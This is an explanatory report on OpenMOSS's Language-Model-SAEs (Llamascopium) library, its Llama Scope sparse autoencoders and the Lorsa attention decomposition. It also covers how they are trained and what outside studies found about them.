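# Language-Model-SAEs (Llamascopium): OpenMOSS's library for sparse autoencoders, transcoders and sparse attention

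## What the library does and how a run works

Language-Model-SAEs is an open-source Python library for studying the internals of language models. Researchers use it to train auxiliary networks, chiefly sparse autoencoders (SAEs), that break a language model's internal vectors into a few parts a person may be able to recognise. They can then use the library to look through those parts one by one. The library comes from the interpretability team of OpenMOSS, a research group under the Shanghai Innovation Institute that works closely with Fudan University. Xipeng Qiu leads the group. Ge, Shu and colleagues, who wrote the library, ask users to cite it as *OpenMoss Language Model Sparse Autoencoders* (2024).

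By April 2026 the project had been renamed Llamascopium. The old package, *lm-saes* (2026), is still on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, but only as a wrapper dated 18 April. It installs llamascopium and makes its contents available under the old name, so existing scripts keep running. The current release in spring 2026 was 2.0.0b34, a beta version.

OpenMOSS seems to have built *Llamascopium* for its own research. The package page lists the project's milestones, each with a link to a paper. The first, from February 2024, is a study of a model trained on Othello games. Later ones include Llama Scope (October 2024), a large set of SAEs for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and Lorsa (April 2025), a sparse substitute for attention layers. The latest, from February 2026, is the Complete Replacement Model, which uses sparse modules in place of both attention and MLP layers. The code is publicly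 available, but it has the untidiness common in research code.

### From activations to features

These language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer keeps a vector for each token position, called the residual stream, and updates it through a series of blocks. Each block has an attention layer and an MLP layer (a multilayer perceptron, or plain feed-forward network). Each layer takes the residual stream as input and adds its output back to it.

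MLP layers process each position separately, while attention layers move information between positions. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and each head can be split into two circuits. The QK (query and key) circuit determines which earlier tokens the head attends to. The OV (output and value) circuit determines what the head reads from those tokens and writes at the current position. Suppose a text has mentioned Ada Lovelace and now reaches "Ada" again. In a head that predicts the surname, the QK circuit picks out the token after the first "Ada" and the OV circuit copies it forward.

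These vectors are hard to interpret. In Pythia-160M, the small model in the documentation's main example, the vector at each position has 768 numbers, and a single number often responds to several unrelated things in a text. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This works tolerably well as long as few features are present at a time.

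An SAE is an attempt to undo the overlap. It takes in the activation vector x from one point in the model and has to predict that same vector, by way of a much longer and mostly empty list z. In slightly simplified notation, the definition in OpenMOSS's *Sparse Autoencoder (SAE)* is

z = σ(Wx + b)  and  x̂ = Vz + c

where W and V are the weight matrices of the encoder and the decoder, b and c are constant offsets, and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. Training minimises the squared distance between x and the reconstruction x̂. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of V is the direction which that feature adds to the reconstruction. Under the TopK rule, σ keeps the K largest entries and drops the rest. Nothing in the formula guarantees that a feature will mean anything to a person. Sparsity only makes it likelier, which is why so much of the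 library is for inspection.

A transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE but a different target. It takes an MLP layer's input and predicts the layer's output, so it imitates a step of computation, while an SAE describes a state. OpenMOSS's *Transcoder (Per-Layer Transcoder)* explains that the software distinguishes them by two settings, the input and output hook points, which are named places in the model where code can copy out activations. If the two hook points are identical, the result is an SAE; otherwise it is a transcoder.

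Lorsa, short for low-rank sparse attention, does for attention layers what a transcoder does for MLPs. It predicts an attention layer's output at every position from the vectors entering the layer, using thousands of heads that each write along a single direction, according to OpenMOSS's *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)*. A Lorsa module must take a whole sequence of vectors as input because attention combines information from different positions.

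### One run, from text to web page

The documentation's home page, OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium*, has a complete configuration for training a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M. The code attaches the SAE to the residual stream after block 6, although the sentence above the code gives block 5. A longer guide, OpenMOSS's *Train Sparse Autoencoders*, explains nearly the same run step by step, but replaces TopK with ReLU, a simpler function that zeroes negative values.

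The example run starts with text from SlimPajama-3B, a subset of about 3 billion tokens from a 627-billion-token corpus. OpenMOSS expects the choice of corpus to matter little. Pythia processes the text in 16-bit precision because generating activations takes up most of the training time. For each token, the library copies the 768-number vector at the chosen hook point.

Vectors from neighbouring tokens in a passage resemble each other, and a training batch full of near-duplicates would be a poor sample. The library therefore collects vectors in a buffer and shuffles them before drawing batches of 4,096. The buffer in the example holds 16,384 vectors, which is sixteen passages if each is 1,024 tokens long, as elsewhere in the guide. A batch therefore probably draws on only a handful of documents. After the shuffle, the SAE has no information about where in a text a vector came from.

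The library also rescales the vectors to an average length of √768, or about 28. Squared error grows with the square of the activations' size, so without this step a learning rate that suits one model could work badly for another. The library then tries several scales for the SAE's starting weights and keeps the one with the lowest initial error.

The SAE has an expansion factor of 8, which gives it 768 × 8 = 6,144 features. K is 50, so fewer than 1% of the features are active for any token. Training on 800 million tokens in batches of 4,096 takes about 195,000 steps. Every 1,000 steps, the trainer logs its progress, including the share of variance in the activations that the SAE explains and the average number of active features, L0 (which should be 50 under TopK). The configuration also has settings to start K high and lower it during the first tenth of training, but the example sets the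 starting value to 50 as well, so K stays at 50 throughout.

OpenMOSS says such a run takes about six hours if Pythia produces the activations on the fly, and about thirty minutes if they are already on disk. Storing the activations from one layer of this very small model takes roughly 1.2 terabytes (800 million vectors of 768 numbers at two bytes each). The same number of tokens from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, would fill about 6.6 terabytes. The half hour presumably excludes the time needed to write the cache, in which case caching is mainly useful for training several SAEs on the same activations to compare settings.

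A trained SAE is two matrices of numbers, so the user makes a second pass through the text to find out what its features respond to. OpenMOSS's *Analyze Sparse Autoencoders* describes this pass. This time the library keeps each passage intact, because a token means little to a human reader without its context. In the example, the library goes through 100 million tokens, records how often each feature fires, and collects the passages where it fires at different strengths, especially the strongest. It stores the results in MongoDB, a database the user has to install separately. The user can then look up a feature from the command line or start a web server to browse all the features.

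The guide shows the command-line view of one feature, number 7,893 in a transcoder for layer 13 of Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. The feature fired about 1.2 million times in 473 million tokens, or roughly once every 390 tokens. Its label is "termination condition". The top passages include a puzzle about taking the last stone from a pile, a game-tree search that stops at a set depth, and two code fragments with variables named for stopping. A fifth, a rule about which characters a name may contain, fits less obviously. This is typical of the method's evidence. A reader names the feature for what its few strongest activations have in common, but most of the 1.2 million activations are weaker and may look different.

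Two other tools help somewhat. Direct logit attribution multiplies a feature's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the residual stream into next-token scores, which gives the tokens the feature directly promotes. This complements the top passages, which show the inputs that activate the feature, and it tends to be clearer for features in later layers. Automated interpretation prompts another language model (GPT-4o in the example configuration) to describe the feature from its top passages. OpenMOSS recommends it for a quick first impression but says it is "not perfect".

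### Other sparse models the library can train

The library supports three more architectures.

- A crosscoder reads from several hook points at once and reconstructs the activations at all of them from a common dictionary of features. OpenMOSS used one in 2025 to follow features across snapshots of a model's pre-training.
- A cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at each layer, and its features can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. Anthropic's researchers built their replacement for the MLPs of an 18-layer model this way in Transformer Circuits Thread's *Circuit Tracing*.
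- A mixture of linear transforms (MOLT) imitates an MLP layer with a collection of linear maps, only a few of which are active for a given token. In early experiments that Anthropic reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread, MOLTs replaced MLPs more faithfully than transcoders did, and for less compute.

### Splitting the work across GPUs

The Pythia SAE has about 9.4 million weights and fits on any graphics card. Llama-3.1-8B has vectors of 4,096 numbers, so an SAE with an expansion factor of 32 has 131,072 features and about 1.07 billion weights in its two matrices (2 × 4,096 × 131,072). At four bytes each, they take up 4.3 gigabytes. Training with Adam, a standard optimiser, also requires a gradient and two running averages per weight, which brings the total to around 17 gigabytes, not counting activations or Llama itself.

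One large GPU can still manage that, but a cross-layer transcoder is much larger. For a model with L layers, it has L encoders and L(L+1)/2 decoders, so Llama's 32 layers require 32 encoders and 528 decoders. Even at an expansion factor of 8, each of these matrices has 134 million weights, for a total of about 75 billion, many times the size of the model being studied.

The library can divide such work in several ways, which users can combine. Data parallelism splits the batch among GPUs. This saves time but little memory, since every portion still needs a full copy of the SAE. Model parallelism (or tensor parallelism) splits the SAE itself. In an example from OpenMOSS's *Distributed Guidelines*, eight GPUs form a two-by-four grid. The first four process one half of the data and the other four process the second half, and within each group, every GPU stores a quarter of the weights. For the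 Llama SAE, a quarter would be 32,768 features. Each GPU computes the activations of its own features, the group finds the K largest among all of them, and the GPUs then add up their partial reconstructions.

Head parallelism applies only to crosscoders. A "head" here is the part of a crosscoder's weights that belongs to one hook point, not an attention head. The source code in OpenMOSS's *Models* shows that different GPUs can store different heads. Since a feature's activation depends on all the hook points, the GPUs have to sum their contributions before applying the activation function.

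To use the ready-made training and analysis scripts, a user only needs to set the number of data-parallel and model-parallel parts, whose product must equal the number of processes. The library relies on PyTorch's tools for treating a tensor split across processes as a single tensor. OpenMOSS says that these tools do not always work properly or efficiently, and that its code handles the pieces manually in "a number of corner cases". The guide gives no instructions for head parallelism.

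### Debts and neighbours

As OpenMOSS acknowledges, much of the pipeline's design comes from SAELens, a library for training SAEs that Joseph Bloom and David Chanin maintain. The pipeline also relies heavily on TransformerLens, which re-implements many transformer models with a uniform set of hook points. The re-implementation introduces small numerical differences from the original models. Users who want to avoid these differences, or who want a model that TransformerLens lacks, can generate activations with Hugging Face's Transformers library instead.

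Language-Model-SAEs can load SAEs in the SAELens format, such as those from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2. It can also export its own SAEs to that format if they use ReLU, TopK or JumpReLU (a ReLU with a learned threshold). Both loading and exporting work only for plain SAEs, and loading from SAELens does not work directly in a multi-GPU set-up.

SAELens is the natural choice for existing SAEs. *SAELens* (Bloom and Chanin, 2024) offers pre-trained SAEs for a range of models, along with tutorials. EleutherAI's sparsify is deliberately small. According to a copy of its README on GitHub, it trains TopK SAEs with few configuration options and always computes activations on the fly, which uses no disk space but makes it slower to compare settings on the same model and data. Language-Model-SAEs lets the user choose whether to compute activations on the fly or store them. It also has many more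 features, including Lorsa and the cross-layer architectures, distributed training and a browser for the results. Someone who wants one ordinary SAE for a mid-sized model may well find the other two libraries easier. OpenMOSS's library makes the most sense for projects that need transcoders and Lorsa modules from the same pipeline.

### Rough edges

PyPI labels the April 2026 wrapper a pre-release that "may not be stable for production use", and the documentation is unfinished. The guidelines for outside developers are still a to-do note, and the section on resuming an interrupted training run contains only "WIP". The chapter on architectures, *Sparse Dictionary Models*, covers SAEs, transcoders and Lorsa, but users of crosscoders or cross-layer transcoders have only the reference pages and the source code. The first Python example for analysing an SAE will not run as printed because it lacks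 a comma and an import.

None of this would delay an experienced programmer for long. Problems with parallelism would be more serious, because the largest models depend on it. The package page for an earlier beta, 2.0.0b8, still under the name *Language-Model-SAEs*, had a warning at the top that the examples were out of date and some parallelism strategies did not work. The warning was gone by 2.0.0b34. According to a comment in the newer source code, saving distributed checkpoints still fails during hyperparameter sweeps because of a PyTorch bug that the team tried and failed to work around.

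## Training sparse autoencoders and transcoders: the Llama Scope release

In October 2024 OpenMOSS released sparse models for every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, which it had trained with the library. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) describes the set. Each of Llama's 32 blocks has sparse models at four sites: the residual stream leaving the block, the attention output, the MLP output, and the step from the MLP's input to its output, which needs a transcoder. Each site has one model with 32,768 features and one with 131,072, or 8 and 32 times the length of Llama's vectors. That makes 256 sparse models (32 × 4 × 2), with about 21 million features in total. The paper calls all 256 of them SAEs, though 64 are transcoders.

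Anthropic and OpenAI had already trained larger dictionaries, with 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet and 16 million for GPT-4, but each covered a single layer of a proprietary model. A dictionary for one layer can show that a feature exists, but researchers need dictionaries for the earlier layers and sublayers to find out how the model computes it. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope had covered every layer of two Gemma 2 models, and Llama Scope did the same for another widely used open model. Zhengfu He and colleagues hoped to save other groups from training the same SAEs again.

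### The training method

Llama Scope trained its SAEs on text from SlimPajama, keeping the dataset's original proportions of web pages, code, books and papers. It used only the first 1,024 tokens of each document, so the training data included no activations from later in longer documents. It also excluded activations at the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a document.

He and colleagues rescaled the activations as in the Pythia example, with a separate constant S for each site:

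S = √D / (average length of x)

D, the number of entries in the activation vector x, is 4,096 here, so the average length becomes 64. A transcoder needs two constants, S_in for the MLP's input and S_out for its output.

The encoder then computes a provisional activation for each feature,

a = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

and gives feature i the score

s_i = a_i × ‖d_i‖

where ‖d_i‖ is the length of the feature's column in the decoder matrix. TopK then applies to these scores, and the features it selects keep their activations a_i. With f for the resulting list, the reconstruction and the loss have the usual form:

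x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec  and  L = ‖x − x̂‖²

The score is the main departure from earlier TopK SAEs, which ranked features by activation alone. Suppose one feature has an activation of 5 and a decoder column of length 1, while another has an activation of 2 and a column of length 4. Ranking by activation favours the first, although the second would add a longer vector to the reconstruction (8 against 5). The activations are also somewhat arbitrary, since doubling a feature's encoder weights and halving its decoder column leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The older remedy was to reset every column to length 1 after each batch and remove the part of each gradient that pointed along the column. The Llama Scope paper conjectures that removing this part of the gradient added noise to Adam's running averages. Scoring by activation times column length makes both steps unnecessary.

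He and colleagues lowered K from D, or 4,096, to its final value of 50 over the first 10% of training. They did this because some features did not fire until halfway through the run when K was fixed from the beginning. A feature outside the top K contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so it gets no gradient and has little chance to improve. In one of the narrower SAEs, lowering K this way reduces the share of active features from one in eight to about one in 655.

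The remaining choices are fairly conventional. The learning rate rises to 0.0008 over the first 10,000 steps and falls back to zero over the last fifth of training. An SAE's encoder starts as the transpose of its decoder, so the SAE reconstructs its input reasonably well from the start. This does not work for a transcoder, because its input and output have different distributions. Llama Scope added no extra loss term to revive dead features because they were rare, though OpenMOSS later qualified this claim for attention outputs.

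### From TopK to a fixed threshold

The trained SAE expects rescaled activations, which would be a nuisance for users. He and colleagues therefore folded the constants into the weights:

W_dec ← W_dec × S_in / S_out

b_enc ← b_enc / S_in

b_dec ← b_dec / S_out

In a plain SAE the two constants are equal, so W_dec stays the same. Llama Scope then divided each decoder column by its length and multiplied the matching encoder weights and bias by that length. This does not change the reconstruction, but each column now gives only its feature's direction, and the activation alone gives the feature's strength.

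Last, He and colleagues replaced TopK with JumpReLU, which keeps activations above a threshold θ and sets the rest to zero. They chose θ after training so that an average of K features are active per token over the training text, whereas TopK allows exactly K on every token.

An invented example with four features, two tokens and K = 2 shows the difference. The threshold is 5.

| | A | B | C | D | TopK keeps | Threshold keeps |
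|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 1 | A, B | A, B, C |
| Token 2 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | A, B | A |

Both rules keep two features per token on average, but TopK discards C on token 1, where it is strong, and keeps B on token 2, where it is weak. Under TopK, whether C is active also depends on the other features, so if a researcher suppressed A on token 1, C would become active. With a threshold, whether a feature is active depends only on its own activation, which makes such experiments easier to interpret. However, the threshold keeps an average of K features only on text like the training text. On other text, the number could rise or fall.

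The published weights do not entirely match this account. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports the decoder column lengths of 40 features in the wide SAE for layer 15. They range from 0.87 to 2.14, whereas the rescaling should have made them all 1. Apparently the files hold the weights from before that step. This affects steering, in which a researcher adds a feature's direction to the residual stream to influence what the model writes. With these weights, the same multiplier can move the residual stream about two and a half times as far for one feature as for another. Comparing steering results across features or SAEs therefore requires checking the column lengths first.

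### How good are the reconstructions?

He and colleagues evaluated the SAEs on 50 million tokens that they had kept out of training. They measured sparsity by L0 and the quality of the reconstruction by explained variance, which they define as

EV = 1 − ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖²

The usual definition divides by the activations' spread around their mean. Dividing by the full squared length instead also gives an SAE credit for reproducing the mean, which its constant offset can do without any features, so scores can look better than they would under the usual definition. The other measure, Delta LM loss, avoids this problem. It is the rise in Llama's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the original activation, which shows how much the missing part mattered.

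The main comparison was with ordinary SAEs, which use ReLU and a penalty on the sum of the activations (an L1 penalty). He et al. trained both kinds on the residual stream at layers 7, 15 and 23, with all other settings equal. TopK reduced L0, the average number of active features per token, from around 150 to 50, while explained variance and Delta LM loss stayed the same or improved. They think this is likely because TopK avoids the L1 penalty, which shrinks every activation, including those that should be large, and because it removes a tail of weak activations that contribute little. Having 50 features to read on a token instead of 150 makes interpretation easier, provided the features mean something.

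*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained SAEs with baselines that keep part of the SAE frozen at random values. The baselines scored 0.79 on reconstruction, against 0.85 for the trained SAEs. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on a test of how well a few features can classify text, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, where the experimenter changes a feature to change the model's output. This result is about SAEs in general, and Llama Scope may do better or worse. Still, it weakens the argument that good reconstruction implies meaningful features. The Llama Scope paper leaves causal tests and task-based evaluations for later work.

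When researchers enlarge an SAE's dictionary, a feature from the smaller SAE often breaks up into several more specific ones, which they call feature splitting. From the geometry of the decoder directions, He and colleagues concluded that splitting also reveals new features, so the 131,072-feature SAEs describe concepts that the 32,768-feature ones do not.

### Llama Scope R1

OpenMOSS later released Llama Scope R1, a suite of SAEs for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The Chinese company DeepSeek made this model by training Llama-3.1-8B on reasoning transcripts from its much larger R1. Neuronpedia's *DeepSeek-R1-Dist-Llama-8B* dates the suite to February 2025. On the Neuronpedia website, anyone can look up a feature, see the passages that activate it and read an automatic label without installing the library or running the analysis themselves.

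A model that reasons at length before answering produces text quite unlike ordinary web pages, so an SAE trained only on web text might miss features that matter for it. OpenMOSS's *Llama-Scope-R1-Distill* contains SAEs trained on three data mixtures. According to its folder names, one set used 800 million tokens of SlimPajama, another used 800 million tokens of OpenR1-Math (a collection of mathematical reasoning transcripts), and the third used 400 million of each. The README is only 31 bytes long, so users have to rely largely on these names. The repository's listed size of 103 gigabytes is consistent with one 32,768-feature SAE for each layer and mixture, since 96 of them would take up that much space at four bytes per weight.

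The three sets could be used to test OpenMOSS's view that the choice of corpus matters little, at least for a model trained to reason. The features on Neuronpedia give a first impression. In the mathematics-only SAE for layer 15, GPT-4o-mini labelled feature 867 "mathematical expressions or calculations involving variables and constants", and the Neuronpedia entry has no score for the label's accuracy. A description this broad would fit many tokens in mathematical text.

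### What outside researchers found

Releasing SAEs publicly also lets other people test them. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs using probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of a text from a model's activations. They assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising spam or telling whether a headline made the front page. Most of their experiments used Gemma 2, but they repeated the core ones on Llama with the wide Llama Scope SAE for layer 16, which has an L0 of 55.

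To build an SAE probe, Kantamneni and colleagues ran each text through the model and took the SAE features at its last token. They kept the features whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and fitted a logistic regression to those. The competing methods, which ranged from logistic regression to small neural networks, used the raw activations. They then tested whether someone who always picks the method that does best on validation data would get better results on fresh data if SAE probes were among the options.

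On Llama, SAE probes gave no significant advantage under normal conditions, with few examples, or with imbalanced classes. They also failed to beat logistic regression when some training labels were wrong. They did stand out on a few individual tasks, more so than on Gemma. The experiment tested the hope that interpretable features would be a better starting point when data are scarce or messy, even though SAE probes arguably start at a disadvantage because the raw vector contains everything the SAE has to work with.

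It did not test whether SAEs can find concepts that nobody had thought to label, which is arguably their main purpose. Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAEs on Gemma to look for misleading cues and mislabelled examples in datasets. The SAEs found some, but simpler methods found much the same ones.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang et al., 2026) questions a common way of identifying reasoning features. Researchers often call a feature a reasoning feature if it activates much more on reasoning transcripts than on ordinary text. But reasoning transcripts are full of stock phrases such as "wait" and "let's break this down", and a feature that responds only to these phrases would also meet that criterion.

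One experiment used the 32,768-feature Llama Scope SAE for the residual stream at layer 16. The researchers ranked its features by how much more strongly they activated on reasoning text than on ordinary text, measured in standard deviations, and took the top 100. They did this separately for two reasoning datasets, one of hard mathematics problems and one of general questions. Then they inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each feature into ordinary text. This raised the activation of 83 of the 100 features for the mathematics set, and 67 for the general questions, by at least 0.2 standard deviations, the usual threshold for a small effect.

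That left 50 features, of which Ma and colleagues examined 37 more closely. They used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to generate a hypothesis about what each feature responded to and write texts to test it. Some texts contained the suspected pattern but no reasoning, and others paraphrased real reasoning without the pattern. None of the 37 met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Gemini classified them as responding to patterns such as formal style, conversational markers and technical vocabulary, with high confidence for 30 of them.

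Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why sparsity might favour such features. Their model splits activations on reasoning text into a fixed part, which reflects a recurring cue such as "wait", and a variable part, which reflects the many ways people can express the same reasoning. The fixed part lies along one direction, while the variable part is spread evenly over many. TopK keeps a strong cue intact but keeps only the largest components of the variable part. If the variable part covers 1,000 directions and K is 50, the surviving components make up only about 28% of its squared length, even with a perfect dictionary. Real activations are surely less tidy, and Ma and colleagues offer the model only as motivation for their experiments.

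These tests are strict. A feature counted as token-driven if even one way of inserting tokens succeeded, and a feature could track reasoning most of the time and still fail against texts written to fool it. Reasoning may also be spread over many features, which the tests could not detect. Still, the result undermines the habit of calling a Llama Scope feature a "reasoning feature" because it is more active on reasoning text. The result does not apply directly to Llama Scope R1, because Ma and colleagues used another team's SAE for DeepSeek's model.

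Other researchers have used Llama Scope to check results from other models. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), which studies whether automatic labels hold up across languages, scripts and rewordings, relies mainly on Gemma 3. It found the same qualitative pattern with Llama Scope, despite the different model and SAE training method. Testing whether a finding holds on a second set of SAEs, trained by a different group, is probably the release's most dependable use.

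### Following features through training

Llama Scope describes a finished model. To study how features form during training, Ge, Shu and colleagues used the library to train a single crosscoder on 32 snapshots of Pythia (*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, 2025; published at ICLR 2026). Separate SAEs trained on each snapshot would number their features differently and, as *Learning to Read Out* (2026) notes, would learn partly different ones.

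Here the snapshots take the place of hook points. They share one activation per feature, but each has its own decoder. A feature therefore keeps its number even if its direction changes, and the length of its decoder column at each snapshot shows how strongly it is present there. Most features began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, and their directions before and after that point were nearly unrelated. Until then, Pythia had mostly learned how often tokens and pairs of tokens occur. Features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that recognise a repeated sequence mostly appeared after step 10,000. Across 100 sampled features, the correlation between complexity (as rated by Claude Sonnet 4) and time of peak strength was only 0.31. Ge and colleagues could disrupt performance on tasks such as subject-verb agreement at snapshots throughout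 training by removing a few tens of features. The matching of features across snapshots is imperfect. Three features for long repeated passages covered separate stretches of training, each appearing abruptly and then vanishing, so a feature that seems to appear or disappear may sometimes have only changed number.

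## Decomposing attention with Lorsa

An SAE trained on attention outputs, like those in Llama Scope, describes what an attention layer writes at a token, but it is less helpful for explaining why the layer attended to one earlier token rather than another. Several heads, each with its own attention pattern, often contribute to the same feature, so no single pattern explains it. Lorsa replaces the layer with much smaller heads that researchers can examine one at a time.

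### Attention superposition

Some attention heads have a recognisable function, such as induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared before, as in the Ada Lovelace example. Most heads are harder to interpret. Robert Krzyzanowski and colleagues inspected every head in GPT-2 small, and more than 90% remained uninterpreted. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers attention superposition as a possible explanation. On this hypothesis, a layer carries out many more small operations, called attention units, than it has heads, so one head handles parts of several units and one unit may span several heads.

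Some heads seem to have several functions. Successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", also complete acronyms and copy words. The failures on GPT-2 are weaker evidence, since a head could have a single function nobody has recognised.

Anthropic's interpretability team deliberately produced attention superposition in a toy model (Olah, Carter and colleagues, 2024, *Circuits Updates*). The team generated five random attention operations and trained a model with only two heads to reproduce their combined effect. The model packed the five operations into the two heads in a regular geometric arrangement, much as earlier toy models had packed features into too few neurons. This mostly did not happen when the operations' OV weights were dense. The experiment shows that attention superposition is possible, but it might not occur in real language models.

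In *Progress on Attention*, the team's 2025 update, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained "multitoken transcoders" on an 18-layer language model. The features of these transcoders move information between tokens using weighted mixtures of the original heads' attention patterns. When the researchers restricted each feature to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features attended between seemingly unrelated tokens more often. They considered this moderate evidence for superposition across heads. They also found signs of superposition across layers, because an SAE trained jointly on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs.

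Before this, they had tried something close to Lorsa. They trained an "attention replacement layer" with many heads to imitate the original layer, with a penalty on complicated QK and OV circuits. It produced some interpretable heads, including induction heads, but the results were messy and the method was hard to scale. They concluded that it could probably work, but not easily. Multitoken transcoders are easier to train because they reuse the original attention patterns, but this also means they cannot explain how those patterns arise.

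### How a Lorsa layer works

Lorsa uses fixed limits instead of the penalties in Anthropic's replacement layer. Each head can read and write only one direction, and only K heads can be active at a token. The layer receives the same vectors as the original attention layer, one per token (x₁, x₂, …), and each head processes them as follows.

1. The QK circuit computes a query q_i = W_q x_i for the current token i and a key k_j = W_k x_j for each token j up to and including i. The attention weights A_ij are the softmax over j of q_i · k_j / √d, where d is the length of the query. They are positive and sum to 1.
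2. The head reads a single number from each token, v_j = w_v · x_j. A head in Llama-3.1-8B reads 128 numbers at this step.
3. The head's activation is the attention-weighted sum of these numbers, z_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j.
4. TopK compares the activations of all the heads at token i and keeps the K largest.
5. Each surviving head adds z_i w_o to the output, where w_o is its fixed output direction.

Training minimises the squared distance between the sum of these contributions and the original layer's output.

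In an invented version of the Lovelace example, suppose a head at the second "Ada" gives "Lovelace" an attention weight of 0.3 and the first token of the text a weight of 0.7. If v is 10 for "Lovelace" and 0 for the first token, then z = 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3, and all of it comes from "Lovelace". The attention weights alone would wrongly suggest that the first token matters more. This can easily happen in practice, because many heads place most of their attention on the first token when they have little to contribute, a pattern called an attention sink. He et al. call the breakdown of z by token the z pattern, and Neuronpedia displays z patterns for Lorsa heads trained on Qwen3-1.7B.

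Ideally, every head would have its own QK circuit. But with 128-dimensional queries and keys, each circuit in Llama needs about a million weights, so 32,768 separate circuits would need about 34 billion for a single layer. He and colleagues therefore had each group of 128 heads share one QK circuit, which leaves 256 circuits. Heads in a group have the same attention pattern and differ only in what they read and write.

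| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads | 6K | 32K |
| Independent QK circuits | 96 | 256 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Weights in the original layer | 2.25M | 64M |
| Weights in Lorsa | 18M | 512M |

The figure of 64 million for Llama's original layer is probably too high. Llama's query heads share key and value weights in groups of four, which brings the layer closer to 40 million. That would make Lorsa about thirteen times the layer's size, rather than eight.

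He et al. trained Lorsa modules for every layer of both models, on 800 million tokens of SlimPajama per model. According to a summary of the paper on the website Papernotes, training took about 2 hours per layer on an A100 GPU for Pythia and 24 for Llama.

### Fetching the operands of 36 + 62

To find heads that matter for a task, He and colleagues removed one head's output at a time and measured the effect on the model's answer. They let the change pass through later MLP layers but not through other attention heads. For simple arithmetic in Llama, they found a family of heads in the middle layers that bring the operands to the final token, where the model produces the answer.

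On the prompt "36+62=", three heads in layer 16 attend to the first operand. One is active when the operand is between 27 and 43, another when its last digit is 4, 5 or 6, and the third when its last digit is 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Three heads in layer 15 attend to the second operand. One is active when it is between 38 and 63, another when it is between 55 and 99, and the third when its last digit is 2, which together leave only 62.

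The heads are less precise than these conditions suggest. He and colleagues derived the conditions by running the model on a 100 × 100 grid of sums, but in the text passages that activate the heads most strongly, the head for 27 to 43 responds to numbers "near 30", and the head for last digits 6 to 8 responds mostly to 7. The heads also only fetch the operands, so other parts of the model must do the addition.

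A head's condition can also change with the operation. The head that detects when the second operand of a sum ends in 2 responds in subtraction when the smaller operand ends in 2, and in multiplication when the second operand is 2 or 12. Llama appears to identify numbers using overlapping rules of thumb, as earlier work on its neurons also suggested.

In Pythia, Lorsa recovered several known types of attention head, often in narrower versions. One head in layer 5 performs induction only for the word "you". When the current word, such as "thank" or "with", came before "you" earlier in the text, the head attends to that earlier "you" and raises the probability of "you" as the next token. Two original heads, which both perform induction more generally, each contribute about half of it. The ICLR version of the paper (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds "subtoken" induction heads, which work on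 characters. In Papernotes' example, after " Marion" has appeared as one token, such a head can complete a later "M" with "arion".

These heads are narrow partly because of Lorsa's design. Jermyn and colleagues looked for a natural width for attention units by grouping features that used the same mixture of heads. They found groups of all sizes, with no sharp division between units that move one direction and units that move many. Lorsa can represent a wide unit only as a collection of one-dimensional heads, so the heads for "you", last names and "ve" may be parts of a single broader induction mechanism.

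### Testing the heads

Zhengfu He and colleagues compared the interpretability of Lorsa heads and SAE features on Pythia. GPT-4o wrote an explanation of each head or feature from eight strongly activating passages. It then used the explanation to predict activations in four more such passages and four random ones, and more accurate predictions gave the explanation a higher score. They repeated the procedure for z patterns and the equivalent breakdown of SAE features. With 12 layers and two kinds of explanation, this gave 24 comparisons, each based on about 100 heads and 100 features. Lorsa heads scored higher in 6 comparisons, SAE features scored higher in 3, and the other 15 were ties.

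This supports rough parity rather than an advantage for Lorsa, since about one of the 24 differences would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Scores for both methods fell in deeper layers. The comparison used only the smaller model.

Another experiment tested whether Lorsa's QK circuits merely copy the original ones. Lorsa left 11.3% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained when its QK weights were initialised randomly, 11.2% when they started from the original weights and were trained further, and 12.4% when they were kept fixed at the original weights. Lorsa therefore learns something that the original attention patterns lack, but using those patterns unchanged raises the unexplained variance by only about one percentage point.

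Shrinking the QK circuits was far more damaging. He and colleagues reduced the length of Pythia's queries and keys while holding the total number of weights constant. The error rose steeply once the length fell below 64, the length in the original heads. Having fewer QK circuits than the original layer has heads was also very damaging. Similarly, Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild attention patterns from one-dimensional QK features and could not match the originals closely with a reasonable number of them. Deciding where to attend may take many dimensions. An induction head, for instance, has to recognise a match for any of thousands of possible preceding tokens.

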